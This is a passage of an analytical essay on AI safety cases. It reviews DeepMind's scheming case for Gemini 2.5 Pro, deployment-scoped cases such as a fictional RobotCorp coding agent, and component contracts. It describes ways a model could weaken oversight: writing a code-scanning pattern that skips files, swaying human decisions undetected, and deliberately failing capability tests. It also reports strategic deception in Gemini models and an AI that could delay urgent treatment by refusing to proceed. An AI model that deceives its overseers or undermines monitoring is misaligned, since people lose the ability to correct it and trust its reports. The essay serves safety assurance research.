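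At first, the reviewers were somewhat confused about what kind of argument this was. DeepMind calls it an inability argument, which in Clymer and colleagues' terms would hold in any realistic setting. But the reasoning about employees makes it partly a control argument, so it holds only where Google monitors its AI systems at least as well as it monitors its staff.

Phuong and colleagues anticipated much of this. The defeaters they listed include that a model may act faster than people can follow, that it may get more opportunities to do harm, and that a company may oversee it less strictly to save money. They still expected the case to hold in the near future. Barrett and colleagues object that Phuong and colleagues neither estimated these risks nor explained why they were acceptable. DeepMind's results add to the doubt about human overseers, since the models in its decision sabotage test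 swayed people's decisions without detection 35 to 56 per cent of the time.

### Awareness from the surroundings

The same difficulty affects situational awareness. A model may not need to work out where it is if its prompt contains the answer. Employees may paste in security documents, memory may keep what the model learned in earlier sessions, and an account with wide permissions may give it access it would otherwise have to find. The reviewers conclude that a model could need less of both abilities than DeepMind assumed, because the deployment can supply part of them.

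The reviewers also give an example of a model weakening the oversight of its successors. A misaligned model that helps maintain the software that scans Google's code for flaws might write a search pattern that skips certain files, leaving a gap for a more capable model to use months later. The reviewers rate the plausibility of this as low to moderate but rising. They think stealth would help the model but would not generally be necessary, because people could not reliably check so much AI-written code. The route exists only if the model works on such tools, which a list of teams and tasks would show.

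Some of the other routes to harm that the reviewers describe do not involve scheming. In one example, an engineer lets a coding agent change the settings of a live system, and a colleague approves the changes without noticing that they make an outage more likely. With the new settings, normal variations in load trigger a chain of failures for Google Cloud customers such as hospitals and airlines. The agent needs neither stealth nor awareness, and it may have no bad intentions.

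This example counts against the top-level claim, which covers any severe harm from a misaligned model and does not mention scheming, though it would be unfair to hold it against an argument about scheming alone. The reviewers understood that DeepMind chose the broad wording deliberately, assuming that oversight would prevent severe harm whatever the cause. They recommend either narrowing the claim to scheming in a stated setting or adding arguments that cover the other routes to severe harm. Even the narrower claim would have to state the setting, because the level of stealth a model would need depends on it.

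### What the test results support

The other premise is that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of the two abilities. To judge the evidence, the reviewers asked how much more likely the test results would be if a claim were true than if it were false. They gave verbal ratings instead of numbers because the probabilities would be subjective and the tests overlap.

| Claim about Gemini 2.5 Pro | Support from the tests |
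|---|---|
| It does not robustly show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks | Moderate |
| It lacks the top human-level stealth that would matter in deployment | Weak |
| It does not reliably notice and lift its own constraints in DeepMind's tasks | Moderate |
| It lacks the basic situational awareness that would matter in deployment | Weak |

Failing awareness tests can be much stronger evidence that a model cannot do the tested tasks than that it would lack awareness in deployment. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model unable to do the tasks fails the tests 95 per cent of the time and a model well able to do them fails 10 per cent of the time. A failure then multiplies the odds of inability by 9.5. But a model that would have all the awareness it needed once Google had connected it to memory, documents and tools might fail the tests 80 per cent of the time without them. A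 failure would then multiply the odds that the model lacked awareness in deployment by only about 1.2.

The eleven awareness tests also overlap. Nine require the model to realise that it must change a configuration file, so the reviewers count about three distinct tests. The tests mostly take place in one session, so they miss awareness that builds up over many. The reviewers found that, of the five stealth tests, only those on covering tracks and evading a monitor meaningfully supported DeepMind's claim. A model could fail "Strategic Rule Breaking" simply because it plans badly.

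The model might also fail on purpose, which would be more troubling. A model aware enough to recognise a test of awareness would have a reason to do badly on it. DeepMind acknowledged this possibility but did not show that it could be ruled out. Separate experiments in *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* measured Gemini models' tendencies rather than their abilities. The models misbehaved in around 2 to 3 per cent of simulated scenarios. They sometimes recognised a scenario as a test, which typically led them to act more safely. Recognising a test can therefore change what a Gemini model does, though this does not show that any model deliberately failed DeepMind's tests.

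Barrett and colleagues go further and argue that testing a model from the outside can never be enough for a decision this serious. Safety engineers typically ask for failure probabilities of around one in a billion in systems that could cause severe harm, and the reviewers know of no way to demonstrate this by such testing alone. By that standard, probably no developer could justify using a frontier model where it could do severe harm. The reviewers also attribute the case's shortcomings in general to the current state of the field.

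### Research or a decision to deploy

The reviewers judged the case as though it was meant to support a decision to deploy, but they could not confirm that this was its purpose. They thought of fourteen possible purposes, including offering a template for others and inviting outside feedback. If Phuong and colleagues meant to demonstrate a method, "model X" and "deployment Y" are placeholders for a later author to fill in, and most of the missing context is excusable. The reviewers call the case unusually explicit about its structure and weak points, and commend DeepMind for releasing the tests.

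Some evidence supports this reading. In version 3.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, published four months after the paper, Google called its misalignment thresholds exploratory and for illustration only, and attached no explicit criteria for accepting risk. On the other hand, Google had cited the case in the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a document that accompanies a release.

Google soon used the reasoning of its 2025 safety case in a report on whether it could release Gemini 3 Pro, though it still called the approach exploratory. Before the release, outside testers found that the model had a "substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances". Google answered that severe harm was very unlikely because the model was not capable enough of stealth and situational awareness.

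The same report contains better evidence for DeepMind's conclusion. Outside testers examined whether Gemini 3 Pro could sabotage AI research. It was better at this than earlier Gemini models, but it did not consistently succeed at complex, multi-step sabotage. The testers thought the model was unlikely to be able to cause a catastrophe on its own by this route during internal deployment. Their tests were closer to the work a model does inside Google than to a puzzle about a configuration file. DeepMind may therefore have been right about its models, even though it had not shown why.

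Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, came out ten days before the review and fills some of the gaps. It defines internal deployment as release restricted to Google employees, which suggests the whole company and not only DeepMind. It also identifies high-risk internal deployments, such as using a model to build security infrastructure or automate AI research. The framework still doesn't specify how much harm counts as severe. Its definition of a model excludes the scaffold, although Google says it tries to test models with suitable scaffolds. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, has separate parts on the scope and key assumptions of its loss-of-control risk assessment.

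Version 3.1 also gives stealth and situational awareness a formal role. A model reaches the new threshold if it has enough of both that, without further safeguards, Google cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control. Google will accept a model for further development and deployment if it reaches none of the company's thresholds, so a finding that a model lacks these abilities now counts towards that decision. For this threshold, Google describes stealth as the ability to get round "basic oversight mechanisms". This standard is easier to meet than matching the best human saboteurs, which makes the threshold more cautious, but assessors still have to know what the basic mechanisms are.

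A model that reaches the threshold will get periodic risk assessments that cover high-risk internal uses. Google requires a safety case only at its higher, "critical" thresholds, so reaching this one would not by itself require the argument that Phuong and colleagues sketched. Google also commits to fully assessing a new model's abilities before its first external release, but employees may already be using the model by then.

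## Scoping the argument to one deployment

The reviewers of Google DeepMind's scheming safety case had to invent a description of the system before they could judge the argument. A company that builds a model into its own product already knows much of the information they lacked, such as who will use the product, what it connects to and whom it could hurt. Many safety engineers therefore want such companies to write the safety cases for their own deployments. They believe a general-purpose model can be assured only as part of a particular system in a particular use.

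Scoping a safety argument to one deployment follows from the arguments of Leveson, Khlaaf and Dobbe, but adds steps that companies can follow. A company picks one use, looks for the hazards that arise there, and argues that the whole system, including the model, is safe enough for that use.

### The BIG argument

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, by Habli, Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York (2025), sets out a detailed structure for such a case and describes it as balanced, integrated and grounded. "Balanced" means that the case weighs safety against other ethical concerns, such as privacy and fairness. "Integrated" means that it connects the social, ethical and technical parts of the argument, and "grounded" means that it follows established safety practice, including close attention to context.

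They draw the case in Goal Structuring Notation, as a set of linked modules.

| Module | What the case has to establish |
|---|---|
| Ethics | The benefits, the remaining risks and any limits on people's autonomy fall equitably on everyone affected |
| System | The AI system is sufficiently safe throughout its working life, both inside and outside its defined operating context |
| Purpose-specific model | A model trained for one job meets the safety requirements that engineers derived from the system's hazards |
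| General-purpose model | The model's capabilities do not cause unacceptable outcomes |

The general-purpose module supports a system module, which supports the ethics module. A developer could complete the general-purpose module with tests, audits and red-teaming and still not have argued that any product is safe. Habli and colleagues can therefore include frontier models without giving up the principle that safety depends on context. A company that adapts a general-purpose model by connecting it to its own documents can justify that arrangement in the purpose-specific module.

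The system module covers more than an operational design domain (ODD) does, because the company also has to argue that the system stays safe after leaving its defined context. A robotaxi company, for example, would have to argue that its car stays safe when it comes across a work zone it was never meant to enter.

Habli and colleagues use the example of a satellite that carries a neural network for spotting wildfires to illustrate how requirements follow from a system's use. Engineers could not derive the numbers in these requirements by studying the network alone. One hazard is that the emergency services miss a fire, so the system must, among other things, identify 95 per cent of the active wildfires that the satellite's instrument captures in the area of interest and place each within 200 metres of its true location. Another hazard is sending firefighters to a fire that doesn't exist,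 so the system must raise no more false alarms than the existing service, which averages 52 a month.

Their example from medicine traces a hazard into a model's training. Researchers used reinforcement learning to build a model that recommends doses of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, for patients with sepsis. Sudden dose changes can badly harm patients. Doctors had made a large change in 3 per cent of a set of cases, but the model recommended one in 35 per cent of the same cases. The researchers gave the model information about how much the dose was changing, added a penalty to its training objective for large dose changes, and retrained it, which reduced the figure to 8 per cent.

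A hospital that buys access to a closed general-purpose model usually cannot change the model's training objective to discourage it from recommending overly fast dose changes. It has to put that protection outside the model, for example in software that blocks such recommendations.

For the general-purpose module, Habli and colleagues adapt Clymer and colleagues' framework. For each capability, the developer argues either that it cannot cause an unacceptable outcome or that controls reduce the risk. They also require a definition of "unacceptable outcome", which DeepMind's case lacked. In their view, developers' capability thresholds often mix up facts about a model with facts about society. For example, a threshold for helping a non-expert make a biological weapon assumes that some non-expert has hostile intentions and the necessary materials.

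They still accept that some capabilities are worrying wherever people use the model, such as hiding behaviour during tests or undermining oversight. They want developers to establish with high confidence that a model does not show such behaviour, without labelling it safe or unsafe, and somebody to assess the safety risk as soon as the deployment is known. This is close to Leveson and Kroll's concession about component tests, but it requires more of the developer, because it is very hard to be highly confident that a model never hides its behaviour.

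This is also the least developed part of the structure. Habli and colleagues say that safety arguments for frontier models have not yet had independent scrutiny. Their sample evidence comes from tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet by the UK and US government institutes, in which attackers could get the model to help with potentially harmful requests despite its safeguards. An integrator with only that evidence would have to design its product assuming that the model's safeguards sometimes fail.

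*What's Your Context* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2025), a paper for the 2026 Safety-Critical Systems Symposium, is written for integrators. Its examples of safety-critical uses range from chat assistants in clinics to software that explains a self-driving car's decisions as it drives. Feakins, Habli and Morgan argue that the way developers build general-purpose models is too complex for established methods, which engineers designed for particular contexts. They therefore review research on general-purpose AI safety for methods that could help, and add both upstream and downstream considerations to the BIG argument for companies that use closed models. So even engineers who start from the deployment want to know something about how the model was developed. McDermid and colleagues describe upstream safety as both a contributor to downstream safety and a concern in its own right.

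### Guards around the model

In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue that the integrator should trust the model as little as possible. In the usual approach, which they call the trustworthiness perspective, developers try to make the model itself reliable through training and testing. Under their dependability perspective, the integrator puts the model behind guards, which are separate components that check what the system is doing while it runs and can step in. Ideally, a guard is simple enough for engineers to understand almost completely. Engineers have long used similar methods for bought-in software of uncertain origin.

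Their reason is that testing alone cannot find enough of the rare faults, which they illustrate with an example from Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving car safety. Suppose one system has 100 serious faults, each of which appears once in 100 million uses, and another has 100,000 serious faults, each of which appears once in 100 billion uses. Both go seriously wrong about once in a million uses. After a billion uses, testers will have seen practically all of the first system's faults and can fix them, but they will have seen only about 1 per cent of the second's.

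Bloomfield and Rushby also expect language models to fail often because they think these systems have no real model of the world. Progress since they wrote has made this view harder to defend. The argument about rare faults doesn't depend on this view, and applies just as well to a model that is almost always right.

Nuclear power stations are an example of layered guards. A control system runs the plant efficiently, a limitation system steps in to keep it within safe bounds, and a shutdown system stops the reactor if safety limits are breached. Only the shutdown system has to meet the very high standard of dependability. The other two keep shutdowns rare, which matters because shutdowns are disruptive and expensive.

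A guard has to detect what is going on around the system, and this is hard without AI. If a self-driving car's guard uses the same perception software as the car, the guard will miss the same pedestrians the car misses. If the guard uses simple sensors instead, it may slam on the brakes for a cardboard box.

Bloomfield and Rushby suggest dividing the operating domain into very small pieces, which they call micro-ODDs, and giving each its own guard. In traffic, the guard might combine forward-looking radar with emergency braking. On a highway, it might control the car's speed using cameras that look further ahead, without AI. Another component recognises which piece the car is in and selects the guard. This component must also be highly dependable, though they think its task may be simple enough to do without AI. That is plausible for telling a highway from a traffic jam, but less so for recognising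 a work zone, which Waymo's cars repeatedly failed to do.

Engineers can more easily anticipate the hazards of a general-purpose model once somebody has chosen a use for it, because they can then work from its function and surroundings. Narrowing the use can also remove hazards. For example, a medical advice service has no need to ask its language model how to make chemical weapons, so its designers can make such requests impossible. A guard that checks the model's outputs also needs to take the context into account. A model asked to rewrite an essay cannot distinguish between helping someone with their English and helping a student to cheat, but a school that installs it for a set purpose has a better chance of knowing.

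Bloomfield and Rushby are doubtful about "guardrails" that developers build into the model through training. Such guardrails share the model's understanding of the situation, so one misreading can make both the model and its guardrails fail. They accept that guardrails may help but say nobody can assure the benefit. They worry that better models will tempt companies to drop their external checks.

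How well the approach works depends on what the model produces. Conventional tools can check a schedule or a piece of software regardless of how it was made, but they cannot check a conversation with a distressed person, so the guard there would itself need to use AI.

### RobotCorp

Barrett, who led the review of DeepMind's case, later tried out the method from the customer's side. For *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) spent 12 weeks on a fictional company, RobotCorp, with four people playing safety experts and decision-makers. They mainly studied how to show that a decision-maker understands a safety case, but in the process they had to define a system and its context from scratch.

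In the scenario, RobotCorp makes robots that share a workspace with people, for example in car factories and biology laboratories. Its chief executive wants engineers to write robot software faster and more cheaply using a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5, Google's latest model. The company has a safety case it considers adequate for code written by people, so the team looked only for new failures the agent could introduce, by scheming or by mistake.

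**Narrowing the use.** The first proposal was general use of Gemini 2.5 throughout RobotCorp. The team hoped to rely on DeepMind's scheming safety case, much as a carmaker relies on a parts supplier's paperwork, but could not. DeepMind's claim was about Google's own use of the model under Google's oversight, which customers don't get. The claim also ruled out only "severe" harm, which Barrett's earlier review took to mean losses above $1 billion, 100 times RobotCorp's limit. The case also had unresolved defeaters, which RobotCorp could not fix.

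The team therefore limited the proposal to a coding agent for the product development team. This excluded, for example, safety engineers using the agent to build the company's safety systems, where a flaw could weaken the checks on everything else.

Once the team had settled the use, it traced how bad code could lead to harm and found that it had to describe a larger system. Nobody could show that the model was incapable of sabotage, so the protection had to come from the company's development process and from the robots. A safety case can rely on those protections only if it shows that they work, so the team had to include them in the boundary.

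| Inside the boundary | Outside the boundary |
|---|---|
| The agent as RobotCorp configures it, with its scaffold and permissions | The base Gemini 2.5 agent as Google supplies it |
| Controls that check the code it writes | The internet and the wider network |
| Changes to the robots that limit the harm if bad code gets through | RobotCorp's corporate functions |
| Monitoring for attacks by the agent on other company systems | Laws, regulators and the person who makes the decision |

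Gemini 2.5 appears in both columns because RobotCorp vouches for its own configured copy but not for the underlying model. The safety case must hold even if the underlying model behaves adversarially.

The top-level claim is that the probability of the agent causing unacceptable harm over the next three months is less than one in 10,000. Unacceptable harm means a loss above $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty, so as written, a single injury would not count. The team counts harm over the whole lifetime of the products that contain the agent's code. These two periods are consistent only if the three months refer to the agent's work and the harm may come years later.

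The claim covers one model version, scaffold and set of permissions. If any of these changes, the agent can propose code but not merge it into the product until RobotCorp has tested the new configuration. This rule is stricter than DeepMind's rough four-month expectation.

The team then divided the one in 10,000 equally between harm from human malice and harm without malice, at one in 20,000 each. It split the second share equally between mistakes and scheming, at one in 40,000 each. It left malice and mistakes to separate safety cases outside the project, so this case covers only a quarter of the risk budget. The claim about scheming through product code uses that entire quarter, which leaves nothing for harm the agent could do by acting directly on RobotCorp's systems. The team acknowledges that it has not yet divided the scheming share between the two.

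**Building the protections.** Against sabotage of the product code, the team proposed a set of checks:

- Software blocks any change that does not trace back to an approved requirement or request.
- Several tools with different methods examine the code in an environment that the agent cannot alter.
- Another tool searches the agent's whole history for changes that are harmless individually but dangerous together.
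- Two people review each safety-relevant change. The reviewing engineer is not the one who prompted the agent and does not see its explanation on first reading.
- If RobotCorp confirms scheming, it suspends the agent and withdraws the agent's work since the last verified version.

The team assumed an adversary that codes at least as well as RobotCorp's best reviewer, knows the full review process, and can spread an attack over any number of changes. This replaces DeepMind's assumption that oversight designed for employees also works on AI. The case still has no figure for the share of attacks that the checks must catch.

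The other protection is in the robots themselves, which would have hard physical limits that no software could override, safety settings the agent could not change, and monitoring independent of their main software. These are guards in Bloomfield and Rushby's sense. They are the strongest part of the design, because a limit on a robot arm's force works the same way whether the bad code came from sabotage or from a mistake, including one by a human engineer. A company whose product was itself software would have no equivalent protection.

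Nearly all the evidence for these protections was still "to be gathered", so the team could not support a decision to deploy. It instead asked whether RobotCorp should pay for more controls and more evidence, leaving the deployment decision for later. The head of product development could decide on this funding at an ordinary project review, and could reverse that decision. The safety case now only has to show that an argument for deployment looks achievable.

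This is a sensible way to avoid a premature decision, and Barrett and colleagues consider it typical of engineering practice. But the new question is partly financial, and the team has not compared the cost of the controls with the time the agent would save, so it cannot yet tell RobotCorp whether the investment is worthwhile.

The team listed 18 defeaters and closed one by withdrawing the claim it challenged. Eleven others concern the inability argument that the team borrowed from DeepMind and plans to remove. The remaining six would still apply without that argument, at least in substance.

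| Open doubt | Team's rating |
|---|---|
| The agent may act faster than its overseers can respond | High |
| The protections may share a weakness, so that one attack defeats them all | High |
| Continued use of the agent may change employees' behaviour in ways nobody can foresee | High |
| Nobody has built a tool like the one that searches the agent's history, so there is no track record to set its targets by | Moderate |
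| Nobody has derived the figure of one in 10,000 | Moderate |
| Safety and security staff might use the agent despite the ban, without anyone noticing | Moderate |

The team partly addresses the doubt about speed by checking code before it enters the product, so the agent has to wait for the checks. It does not think better evidence or arguments could settle the doubt about employees.

A comparison with official British guidance on human insiders revealed more gaps. The team had not considered that the agent might manipulate employees or help an outsider get into the company's systems. It had left misuse to a separate safety case, and suggested that in a real project this might mean it had chosen the wrong risks to study. Suspending the agent would also not affect code already running in robots customers have bought, which RobotCorp would have to audit and perhaps recall.

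### The written domain and the real one

RobotCorp's case depends on a written description of the agent's work, and Ryan and McDermid question whether such descriptions match what machine learning can handle. A written domain works for conventional equipment partly because the human operator understands the operating conditions much as the designers do and can react when conditions change, whereas a machine-learning component lacks that understanding.

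Ryan and McDermid cite the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The software kept changing its classification of a person pushing a bicycle and lost its information about the person's path each time. They argue that a tighter description, or more testing of unusual cases, would at best cover a few more cases and might give engineers false confidence.

One proposal is to examine the trained model to find the domain in which it actually works, and compare this with the written domain. Engineers would handle gaps between the two through the wider system where they could, and retrain the model only if a gap was serious and nothing else would deal with it. It is unclear whether this is feasible, because someone would have to translate the model's internal representation into terms a safety analyst could use, and each round of training could shift the actual domain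 again.

RobotCorp would find this harder still, because it cannot look inside Google's model. "Product code for our robots" is a clear description to an engineer, but the agent might write excellent code for one type of motor controller and subtly wrong code for another. RobotCorp could discover this only by testing the agent's work. The physical limits on the robots help because they work even if RobotCorp does not know where the gaps are.

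A written context can also misdescribe how people work. Habli and colleagues cite a study of how nurses in intensive care give drugs through a drip. The official procedure calls for a written prescription first. In an emergency, or when a doctor is too busy to write one, nurses may start the drug on the understanding that the prescription will follow. An AI system designed around the official procedure could refuse to proceed and delay urgent treatment. Habli and colleagues recommend studying how people actually do a task before automating any part of it.

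The RobotCorp team had similar doubts about its own description. The member responsible for judging it was unsure how human reviewers would behave under pressure to approve code quickly, and pointed out that the agent could become more capable as it learned about the code and the reviewers. The model version, scaffold and permissions would stay the same, so nothing would trigger a new test.

### What narrowing gives up

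Companies buy general-purpose models largely because one model can do many jobs. The current safety case does not cover use by RobotCorp's staff outside product development, and each new use would need its own analysis. Developers who use the agent must also accept double reviews of safety-relevant code, as well as tools that sometimes block good work.

RobotCorp gave up less than it may seem, because it kept the use it cared about most, and the uses it excluded included some of the most dangerous. Buhl and colleagues' preference for a broad scope is more convincing for a public chat assistant, which is useful because people can ask it about anything. Its operator could make a much better safety case by restricting it to cooking or tax returns, but it would then be a different product. Bloomfield and Rushby add that the real boundary of such a system may be much larger than the chatbot, because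 the chatbot takes part in its users' social lives.

Writing the cases also takes a lot of work. After 12 weeks, the RobotCorp team had developed only one route to harm in depth, had no real evidence, and had left two large branches to others. Most companies that use AI models don't have safety engineers who could do even that much. Barrett and colleagues call it a major structural problem that millions of deployers must each design their own controls, and they want developers to share the work by supplying component safety cases.

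### Harms that no single case covers

Separate cases can all be sound and still miss a harm that builds up across deployments. Suppose 1,000 companies each use a coding agent under a case like RobotCorp's, and each only just meets the limit of a one in 10,000 chance of unacceptable harm every three months. Over a year, that makes 4,000 three-month periods and an expected 0.4 incidents. If the incidents are independent, the chance of at least one is about 33 per cent. A regulator might reasonably find that too high, even though every company met its target.

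The incidents would probably not be independent, because many of the companies would use the same model. One flaw in the model could cause similar faults in several manufacturers' robots in the same month. The expected number of incidents would still be 0.4, but years without incidents would be more common and bad years much worse. RobotCorp could not detect this pattern from its own records.

RobotCorp's team noticed the related problem that its example might help make AI-written code normal across the industry for products that can injure people. The team judged that its decision did not depend on this and set the problem aside. That is reasonable for one company's decision, but every other company can reason the same way.

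Some of these harms have no obvious owner. Bloomfield and Rushby describe how text written by language models fills the web and then becomes training material for later models, which could lower the quality of both. No hospital or robot maker would list this as a hazard of its own system. The BIG argument comes closer than most to addressing such harms, since its ethics module deals with who benefits from a system and who bears the risks, and one module can cover several systems. But a company completing the module would still be considering its own systems.

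McDermid and colleagues think national AI regulators could deal with society-wide problems, such as the use of general-purpose models to influence elections, and advise industry regulators. Bloomfield and Rushby want citizen groups, government agencies and companies to monitor AI's effects on society, including slow ones such as rising unemployment. They doubt that anyone can predict such harms. Nobody foresaw, for example, that paying for websites through advertising would lead to the tracking of almost everything people do online. They therefore emphasize noticing harm early and making institutions resilient to it more than prediction. The monitors would need deployers to report what goes wrong, since each sees only its own incidents.

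## Treating the model as a component with stated conditions of use

The component approach splits the safety argument between the developer, who knows the model, and the integrators, who know their products. The developer lists the conditions under which its claims about the model hold. Each integrator shows that its system meets those conditions and argues that the whole product is safe. The developer writes its half, the component safety case, once for many products, and does not have to claim that the model is safe in itself.

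### Parts for unknown machines

Carmakers buy many parts from suppliers who did not know which car they were designing for. ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems, calls such a part a "safety element out of context". *Using Safety Contracts to Guide the Integration of Reusable Safety Elements*, by Šljivo, Gallina and colleagues, describes how suppliers develop these parts and carmakers integrate them. Engineers normally derive a part's safety requirements from an analysis of the vehicle. A supplier without a vehicle must instead assume what job the part will do, what equipment will surround it and what hazards it could contribute to, then develop the part to meet the resulting requirements. When a carmaker chooses the part, its engineers compare these assumptions with the real vehicle and analyse the effect of any mismatch.

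The customer does most of the checking. *Abbreviations and Definitions*, a reference page from the chipmaker Microchip, states that the system integrator must verify and fulfil every assumption of use. Suppliers also check some assumptions themselves. In Electronic Specifier's *Components taken out of context*, Michael Frese of the chipmaker Renesas explains that his company designs parts around certain use cases and confirms its assumptions with carmakers and their main suppliers when development starts. This is practical for a supplier with a limited number of large customers, but the developer of a popular AI model could consult only a small fraction of its customers.

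In industrial control, the equivalent document is the safety manual, which the standard IEC 61508 requires for any part that claims to comply with it. The 61508 Association's *Functional Safety Certificates and Safety Manuals* (2022) offers a 22-item checklist for these manuals, including the intended applications, how the part can fail and how often, any functions that should not be used for safety purposes, environmental limits, maintenance, and how to report faults. The standard does not require certificates, and a certificate is not sufficient without a manual.

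The safety manual describes failures by their effects at the part's outputs. According to the Association, nobody can class a failure as safe or dangerous without knowing the application. A valve that sticks shut might protect one plant and cause a dangerous build-up of pressure in another, which is Leveson's point about valves. Under the manual, the supplier therefore reports the failure and the system's designer judges the danger.

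The Association also warns buyers not to overinterpret quoted failure rates and safety grades. Engineers can predict equipment failure rates only to within an order of magnitude, so a rate quoted to two or three decimal places is misleading. IEC 61508 grades complete safety functions, such as detecting high pressure and closing a valve, from 1 to 4. A supplier may advertise the highest grade its part can support, but the same part may earn no grade in some configurations.

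European railways have a similar arrangement for signalling electronics under EN 50129, which BSI's *BS EN 50129:2026* (2026) adopts in Britain. The standard separates the safety case for a generic product from the case for a specific application, such as one installation on one line. It aims to let railways in different countries accept each other's approvals of generic products, but not of specific applications. The supplier of a generic product gives the customer "safety application conditions", which state what the product's safety claims assume and what the customer must do. Ireland's rail regulator, the CRR, accepts only an application-specific case as the basis for authorisation, though a generic product's case may support it and so save work.

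### Assumptions and guarantees

All three industries use the same reasoning, which Šljivo and colleagues write as a contract ⟨A, G⟩. The supplier gives evidence that the component provides the guarantee G if its surroundings satisfy the assumptions A. The integrator shows that A is true in its system and can then rely on G, but still has to show that G, together with everything else in the system, controls the hazards.

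Their example is a software component that moves the lifting arm of a wheel loader, a vehicle for shifting earth and rubble, to a stored position. Some of its contracts must hold in every machine. Under one of these, the manufacturer must set a speed limit of no more than 20 km/h, and the component switches itself off whenever the vehicle exceeds that limit. Other contracts, including one for accuracy, hold only in some machines. The accuracy contract assumes that the angle sensor is accurate to 0.02 radians, the arm's movement deviates by at most 0.01 radians, and the stored position adds no error. The component itself may add up to 0.01 radians of error, so the arm stops within 0.04 radians, or a little over two degrees, of its target.

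Šljivo and colleagues examine the component in two loaders from the same product line. The giant loader works on closed sites, at tasks that need little precision. It does not meet the accuracy assumptions, so the guarantee does not hold, but it isn't needed because a badly placed arm is not hazardous there. The small loader often works outside construction sites, where precision matters much more. Its engineers fitted a better angle sensor and added a code that detects accidental changes to the stored position, so the guarantee holds.

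An integrator whose system fails a condition can therefore change the system or do without the guarantee, but somebody must first notice the failure. Software can check the conditions that engineers have written formally. Šljivo and colleagues leave other conditions in ordinary language for people to review, and people must also match the requirements the supplier assumed with the real ones.

### A model that reads discharge letters

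In a hypothetical example, a hospital builds a tool that uses a language model to turn each discharge letter into a list of the patient's medicines. The model's developer has tested the model on this kind of task and guarantees that, under certain conditions, it leaves out a medicine in at most one letter in 200.

| Developer's condition | What the hospital does |
|---|---|
| The tool uses a named version of the model with the developer's instructions | Its software refuses to run any other combination |
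| Letters are typed, in English and no longer than ten pages | A filter sends all other letters to a pharmacist |
| The model only receives a letter and returns text | The hospital gives it no access to other systems |
| A person checks each list before anyone prescribes from it | A pharmacist compares the list with the letter |

The pharmacist's check is listed as a condition of use because the developer's analysis of harm relies on someone catching the model's omissions. The check does not change how often the model leaves something out. Conditions of use can thus include duties as well as facts about the setting.

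If the hospital handles 10,000 suitable letters a year, up to 50 lists will lack a medicine. If trials show that pharmacists catch nine omissions in ten, up to five will get through. The hospital must then decide whether that is tolerable, which depends on the patients and the medicines. A shop using the same model to summarise shoe reviews could accept far more omissions.

Suppose the hospital removes the filter and lets the model read scanned letters as well. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, propose a method for machine-learning components that work in varied conditions. They divide the operational design domain (ODD) into situations, give the component separate assumptions and a probabilistic guarantee for each, and combine these with estimates of how often each situation occurs. In its simplest form the result is a weighted average:

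overall failure rate = p₁f₁ + p₂f₂ + …

Here p is the share of cases that fall into a situation and f is the failure rate in that situation. If the model leaves out a medicine in 10 per cent of scanned letters and 0.5 per cent of other letters, and 4 per cent of the hospital's letters are scans, the overall rate is 0.96 × 0.005 + 0.04 × 0.1, or 0.88 per cent. That is 88 letters in 10,000, of which 40 are scans. At another hospital, where 40 per cent of letters are scans, the same model would leave out a medicine in 430 letters in 10,000.

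The developer can estimate the failure rates, but only the hospital knows its mix of letters. Those estimates are uncertain, so Herd and colleagues represent the guarantees as beliefs and update them as evidence arrives. One source of evidence is shadow mode, in which a component runs alongside the real process and engineers record its outputs without acting on them.

### DeepMind's case in a customer's hands

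Google DeepMind did not design its scheming safety case for customers, and Barrett and colleagues could not reuse it for RobotCorp, their fictional robot maker. The safety case relied on Google's own oversight, its harm threshold was far too high, and it had unanswered defeaters.

The oversight was a hidden assumption, and RobotCorp could not substitute its own because DeepMind had given no measure of how good the oversight had to be. The team reasoned that the assumption offered no protection because no measurement could show it to be wrong. They replaced it with a claim that RobotCorp could test by planting harmful changes in the code and counting how many its checks caught.

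The harm threshold has a simpler problem. A claim that ruled out losses above $10 million would satisfy RobotCorp and any customer with a higher limit, but DeepMind's claim ruled out only far larger losses. A developer that wants many customers to reuse its case would have to set the threshold near the lowest of their limits, which makes the claim harder to support.

Some of the open defeaters concern flaws in DeepMind's own tests that a customer cannot fix. For example, the human scores were noisy, and on two of the five stealth tasks the comparison between people and the model was the reverse of what the argument needed. Other defeaters arise because a customer changes the system. RobotCorp's scaffold, tools and stored context might give the agent stealth abilities that the tested model lacked.

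The team also checked whether any of four simplifications in the argument, such as using human stealth as a stand-in for AI stealth, was close enough to the truth to be useful. It found too little evidence for three and had already replaced the fourth. These findings count strongly against reusing an argument about one company's own deployment, but they don't show that a developer couldn't write a sound component case for customers.

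### What a developer would have to supply

Barrett and colleagues recommend that developers provide three things, modelled on the practice in cars, industrial control and railways:

- **Application conditions.** The developer states what its claims assume about use and what the integrator must do.
- **Failure and vulnerability analysis.** The developer describes how the model fails, how attackers could exploit it and how it might scheme. It also analyses reliability, so that integrators can judge how often their controls will have to cope.
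- **Data for modelling an adversary.** The developer publishes capability tests in a form that helps an integrator decide how skilled an opponent its controls must withstand. The results apply to an identified configuration of the model.

Barrett and colleagues found no frontier developer that makes component safety cases available, though some published documents contain parts of one. The key assumptions in Google's October 2026 report on Gemini 4 Argon are close to application conditions, but an integrator would also need to know which of them it must ensure hold in its own system. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report contains a single judgement about external use, which is not enough for a bank to work out what access it can safely give the model.

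Failure analysis is further along in a sense, because developers publish examples of bad behaviour. An engineer at RobotCorp could use Anthropic's 2026 list of unintended actions to look for similar hazards, but to estimate the risk, the engineer would need to know how often such actions occur in work like RobotCorp's.

The test scores in Google's report on Gemini 3 Pro are closer to data about an adversary, but many come from puzzles about configuration files. RobotCorp would instead want to know how well the model could hide a flaw in motor-control software while working inside a coding agent.

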